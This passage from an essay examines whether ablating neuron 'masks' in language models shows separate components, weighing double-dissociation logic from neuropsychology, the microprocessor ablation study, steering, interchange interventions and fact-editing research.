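John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a stricter criterion in 1988, and returned to the problem in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003). Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, set out the argument behind it. Suppose a single process with efficiency p determines performance on both tasks:

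t₁ = g₁(p), t₂ = g₂(p).

If each function only rises or only falls, the two scores must always move in the same direction or always in opposite directions. Dunn and Kirsner looked for a pattern that no single process of this kind can produce. In this pattern, called a reversed association, the scores move together between some conditions and in opposite directions between others.

For example, an unaltered model might classify 80 per cent of angry recordings and 75 per cent of sad ones correctly. Those scores might change to 60 and 85 per cent with the anger mask, and to 65 and 60 per cent with background noise and no mask. The mask lowers the score for angry recordings and raises the score for sad ones, but the noise lowers both, so a single response-bias parameter can't explain all three results.

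This is a modest conclusion, because the two processes could be how clearly the model hears the voice and how readily it answers "anger". Neither is a component for anger. Dunn and Kirsner also held that a reversed association requires processes that are functionally independent, meaning that neither determines the other. Kadlec and van Rooij refute this with a counterexample. Let p₂ = −p₁², and let performance on the first task be

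t₁ = p₁ + p₂ = p₁ − p₁².

As p₁ grows from zero, t₁ rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. If performance on the second task rises steadily with p₁, the two scores rise together up to that point and then move in opposite directions, even though p₁ completely determines p₂.

### Plaut's network and the word "module"

The best-known objection to inferring separate components comes from work on an artificial neural network. Two patients with reading disorders showed a double dissociation between concrete words, such as "chair", and abstract ones, such as "truth". One read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete words correctly, while the other read 13 per cent of abstract words and 67 per cent of concrete words. In 1995 David Plaut reproduced this kind of pattern in a network that had learned to pronounce 40 written words by way of their meanings.

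In this network, direct connections produce a rough version of a word's meaning, and a loop through "clean-up" units then refines it. The network uses both for every word. Removing 20 per cent of the direct connections mainly impaired abstract words, while removing 70 per cent of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete ones. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so the loop could do more to correct errors in them. *Commentary on Thomas* notes that, by standard reasoning, the result would have been evidence of separate modules for concrete and abstract words.

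Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), replies that the two sets of connections contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and that the only disagreement is over whether to call them modules. He suggests avoiding the word. But the distinction matters for emotion masks. Ablation might damage a stage that sharpens unclear signals, and anger might need this stage more than sadness does. The self-effect would then be real, but "anger neurons" would be the wrong name for what the mask removed.

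Bullinaria also warns that a single unit in a small network can act as a module. He and Nick Chater found that apparent double dissociations disappeared as they made their networks larger. Reliable results could require tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task needed.

Large language models have plenty of neurons, but how researchers choose which ones to mask is another problem. Ganis and Chater quote two conditions that Shallice set for any distributed network offered as a counterexample: each neuron must have little influence on the output, and the damaged neurons must not be picked by a complex algorithm "determined by the dissociation to be explained". A stroke meets the second condition, but a selector that ranks neurons by how differently they respond to anger and sadness comes close to violating it. Such a selector can pick neurons from all over the network that no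 natural injury would damage together. A clean diagonal is therefore easier to get with masks than with patients, and is weaker evidence that the neurons form a unit.

One could test this with made-up classes that nobody believes to be units. If a mask for "Bulgaria or Brazil" damaged answers about both of those countries but not about India or Ireland, and a mask for "India or Ireland" did the reverse, the damage would fall only on the diagonal. That would show that the model can lose one set of answers without the other, but not that it groups Bulgaria with Brazil.

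The neurons may also not fall into separate groups. Shallice gives the example of two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre but not at 15, and the other shows the reverse. Their deficits form a double dissociation, but the cells for the two positions belong to one continuous map. Neurons that respond to different degrees of agitation in a voice could form a similar continuum, with the anger mask at one end and the sadness mask at the other. In that case, the damage from the anger mask should decrease gradually from very agitated to calm recordings, whatever their labels.

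### How defenders answer

Davies argues that most of these objections attack a claim that neuropsychologists don't need. A double dissociation doesn't prove that there are separate components, just as no other observation proves a theory. It can still favour one explanation over another. If D is the double dissociation, C the theory of separate components and N a rival theory, then by Bayes' theorem

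P(C | D) / P(N | D) = [P(D | C) / P(D | N)] × [P(C) / P(N)].

The first fraction on the right shows how much the evidence shifts the odds.

Davies applies this to an experiment by Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow. They trained a network to form plurals and past tenses by a single route, then removed a random 1 per cent of its connections in 13,720 different ways. In 126 cases, the network kept at least 95 per cent of its performance on regular verbs but no more than half on irregular ones. In one case, it did the reverse. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, describe such cases as the expected tails of a bell curve.

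A single-route network can produce a double dissociation by chance, but it rarely does. Davies puts the probability that two randomly drawn lesions form such a pair at about 1.3 in a million. If a two-route network produced such pairs more often, finding one would be evidence for two routes, provided nobody had searched thousands of lesions for it. The ratio of 126 to 1 is also informative, because Plunkett and Bandelow would expect separate routes to produce a more even balance.

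A clean diagonal can be strong evidence against one rival explanation and weak evidence against another. Suppose, for illustration, that separate emotion components would produce a clean diagonal 90 per cent of the time, random differences between masks 1 per cent of the time, and changes in response bias 80 per cent of the time. A clean diagonal would then multiply the odds of separate components over random differences by 90, but over response bias by only 1.125.

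Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) argue from their models of spelling that damage can also be informative about systems without sharp boundaries. Even Chater, a long-standing critic who rejects double dissociation as a general method for discovering structure, accepts that a single dissociation can challenge a specific model. For example, some connectionist models of reading cannot easily explain patients who can read whole words but not invented ones. Researchers can use masks in a similar way if they first state which model they want to rule out, such as one in which anger and frustration share a single detector.

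All these arguments assume that the undamaged parts keep working as they did before. For transformers, self-repair makes this doubtful.

### The microprocessor and its Donkey Kong transistors

One can check the inference on a system that engineers designed, because its structure is known. In their 1991 study of isolable processes, Chater and Ganis analysed a memory circuit with seven logic gates. In one mode it repeats each input as it arrives, and in the other it holds one input and ignores the rest. Of 30 possible faults, 5 disabled only repetition, 9 disabled only holding and 16 disabled both. Each of the circuit's larger functional parts serves both tasks, even though the selective faults suggest a separate module for each task.

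Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did the same on a larger scale. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers, and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time. After each removal they checked whether the processor could still start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

| Effect of removing the transistor | Number of transistors |
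|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| One or two games fail to start | 385 |

The last figure is the total minus the other two. Disabling some of these transistors stopped only one game, so one could call them Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to parts with simple functions, such as adding numbers, that one game happens to need when it starts and another doesn't. The result is unlikely to hold for other games.

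The comparison with language models has limits. A game's instructions are in its program, not in the processor, so no transistor could have been specific to Donkey Kong. A language model's knowledge is in its trained weights, so a neuron could in principle be specific to anger. A processor also has little redundancy, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge when they compare it with a brain. Finally, a culture mask removes thousands of neurons instead of one transistor. The experiment shows that selective damage can mislead, but not how often it does so in language models.

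Jonas and Kording suggest that narrower tasks would have helped. If the processor had performed the same mathematical operation at every step, removing transistors might have revealed which ones that operation needs. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes testing neuroscientists' methods on artificial networks, which researchers can observe and manipulate completely. For ablation, one could train small networks in which classes either share a detector or have separate ones, and count how often masks lead to the right conclusion.

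*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) uses the example to argue that current interpretability research, including probing classifiers and activation patching, repeats the same mistake. This goes too far, because some interventions can reveal what a part does. If someone copied the number that stores the player's position from one moment of a game to a later one, the player would appear in the earlier place. That would be much better evidence of what the number means than a game that fails to start.

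### Four roles behind the same diagonal

Ablating the neurons in an anger mask could produce a large self-effect and small cross-effects whichever of four roles they play. They might represent the speaker's anger in a form that the model uses for any question to which anger is relevant. They might carry the signal onward after other components have detected the anger. They might supply an input that this detection depends on, such as loudness. Or they might promote the word "anger" as an answer.

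Further tests can help to separate these roles. The table shows what to expect if all the neurons in a mask had the same role.

| Role | Does ablation impair recognition of quiet anger? | Does it impair questions about anger that avoid the word? | Can a classifier read anger from layers before the masked neurons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represent anger | Yes | Yes | Perhaps only its cues |
| Carry the signal onward | Yes | Yes | Yes |
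| Supply loudness | Hardly | Yes, for loud speakers | Perhaps only its cues |
| Promote the word "anger" | Yes | No | Yes |

One question that avoids the word is whether the speaker needs an apology or comfort. The last column is the least reliable, because a classifier may find anger in a form that the model doesn't use.

The distinction between the first two roles also depends partly on how they are defined. Neurons that pass on a signal about anger carry information about it that the model uses, so they could meet all four of Yetman's conditions for representation. A real mask, with thousands of neurons across many layers, probably contains neurons with different roles.

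### What steering adds

Steering tests whether amplifying the neurons pushes the answer towards the concept. This helps to rule out neurons that the model needs but that don't determine its answer. In the emotion study, amplifying the selected neurons raised accuracy on the target emotion, so they are probably not just a general requirement for recognising it.

But steering should succeed for all four roles. Amplifying loudness neurons could make a speaker seem angrier, and amplifying neurons that promote the word "anger" would produce more "anger" answers whatever the model heard. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edits at given locations in a language model and found that edits at random locations could change its behaviour as effectively as training the whole model. So a successful edit is little evidence that the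 behaviour normally depends on that location.

### Swapping activations between matched inputs

An interchange intervention asks for more than a rise or fall in accuracy. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) developed the method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* to test whether parts of a network correspond to the steps of a proposed procedure. The researcher runs the model on a source input s, records the activations of a set of neurons M, and then runs the model on a base input b with those activations in place:

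answer = model(b, with M set to its activations on s).

The hypothesis about M must predict the new answer in advance.

For example, a woman says "The train is late" sadly in the base recording and with quiet anger in the source recording, at the same volume. In the base prompt, anger is option 2 and sadness is option 3, and in the source prompt anger is option 4. The unaltered model answers 3 to the base and 4 to the source. The researcher copies the activations of the neurons in the anger mask and those in the sadness mask, because copying only the anger neurons would leave the model with signs of both emotions. The researcher copies them only at the last token position, where the model is about to answer.

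| What the neurons carry at that position | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The speaker's emotion | 2 |
| The number of the chosen option | 4 |
| Only loudness | 3 |

The answer 2 would be especially informative because the unaltered model doesn't give it to either prompt. To produce it after the swap, the model must combine anger from one prompt with the order of options from the other. Zeroing the neurons could produce a 2 only by accident. A second test could be to ask the model whether the speaker needs comfort or an apology. If the neurons carry the emotion and the model uses it to answer such questions, the swap should change the answer from comfort to an apology.

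Over many pairs, researchers can report how often the model gives the predicted answer and compare that rate with the rate for random masks of the same size. They also need to check that other answers stay the same. For instance, if the two speakers differ in gender, the swap shouldn't change the model's answers about gender.

In Antverg and Belinkov's experiment with Spanish words, shifting neurons changed a word's gender but zeroing them didn't, which suggests that shifting can detect effects that zeroing misses.

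A failed swap is harder to interpret. The neurons may have their effect at the audio positions, so that changing them at the last position is too late. Other neurons may also still carry the original emotion and outweigh the swapped ones. Swapping at the audio positions is difficult too, because two recordings of the same sentence rarely have the same rhythm, and the researcher has to decide which moments correspond.

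A successful swap also leaves open whether the neurons represent anger or only pass the signal on, since both kinds should give the same result. Swapping very many neurons makes success trivial, because the model is then largely processing the source input, which in the example would tend to produce the answer 4. Even with matched recordings, the swap may create a mixture of activations that no real input produces.

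Searching for the best directions to swap leaves more room for error than using a fixed list of neurons. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that swapping along such a direction can change the answer through a normally dormant pathway. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed arbitrarily complex mappings between a network and a proposed procedure in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Even language models with random weights then passed the test perfectly on a task they couldn't perform, which was to complete sentences with the right name. An anger mask chosen beforehand and tested on new pairs avoids most of this problem.

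### Finding a fact and changing it

Researchers who edit facts in language models have found that the place where an intervention has a large effect is not always the best place to change the model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues added noise to the subject of a factual prompt, then restored the model's internal states one at a time. Restoring states in the middle layers often brought back the right answer. They took this as evidence that feed-forward blocks in those layers store facts, and changed facts by editing weights there.

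*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether locating a fact in a model helps predict where it can be edited. For each fact, the study compared how strongly restoring a layer brought back the answer, a method called causal tracing, with how well editing that layer replaced the fact. The tracing results predicted almost nothing about editing success, and edits could succeed in layers where tracing gave no sign that the fact was stored. One of several other editing tasks showed a relationship between tracing and editing success, but even there the choice of layer was a far better predictor.

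The tracing results could still be right, because a later layer can override a fact that an earlier one supplies. But editing results can't confirm or refute a claim about where the model stores something. The failure to improve a model's Urdu by strengthening its Urdu neurons is a similar case.

Later work suggests that the kind of localisation matters. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared components chosen mainly for their effect on the output with components that look up facts about a subject. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the question or answer format changed, and were harder to undo by retraining. An anger mask selected and tested only through the model's choice of label belongs with the components chosen for their effect on the output. If its neurons instead carry information about anger that the model uses for many purposes, ablating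 them should also impair answers about why the speaker is upset and what might calm the speaker down.
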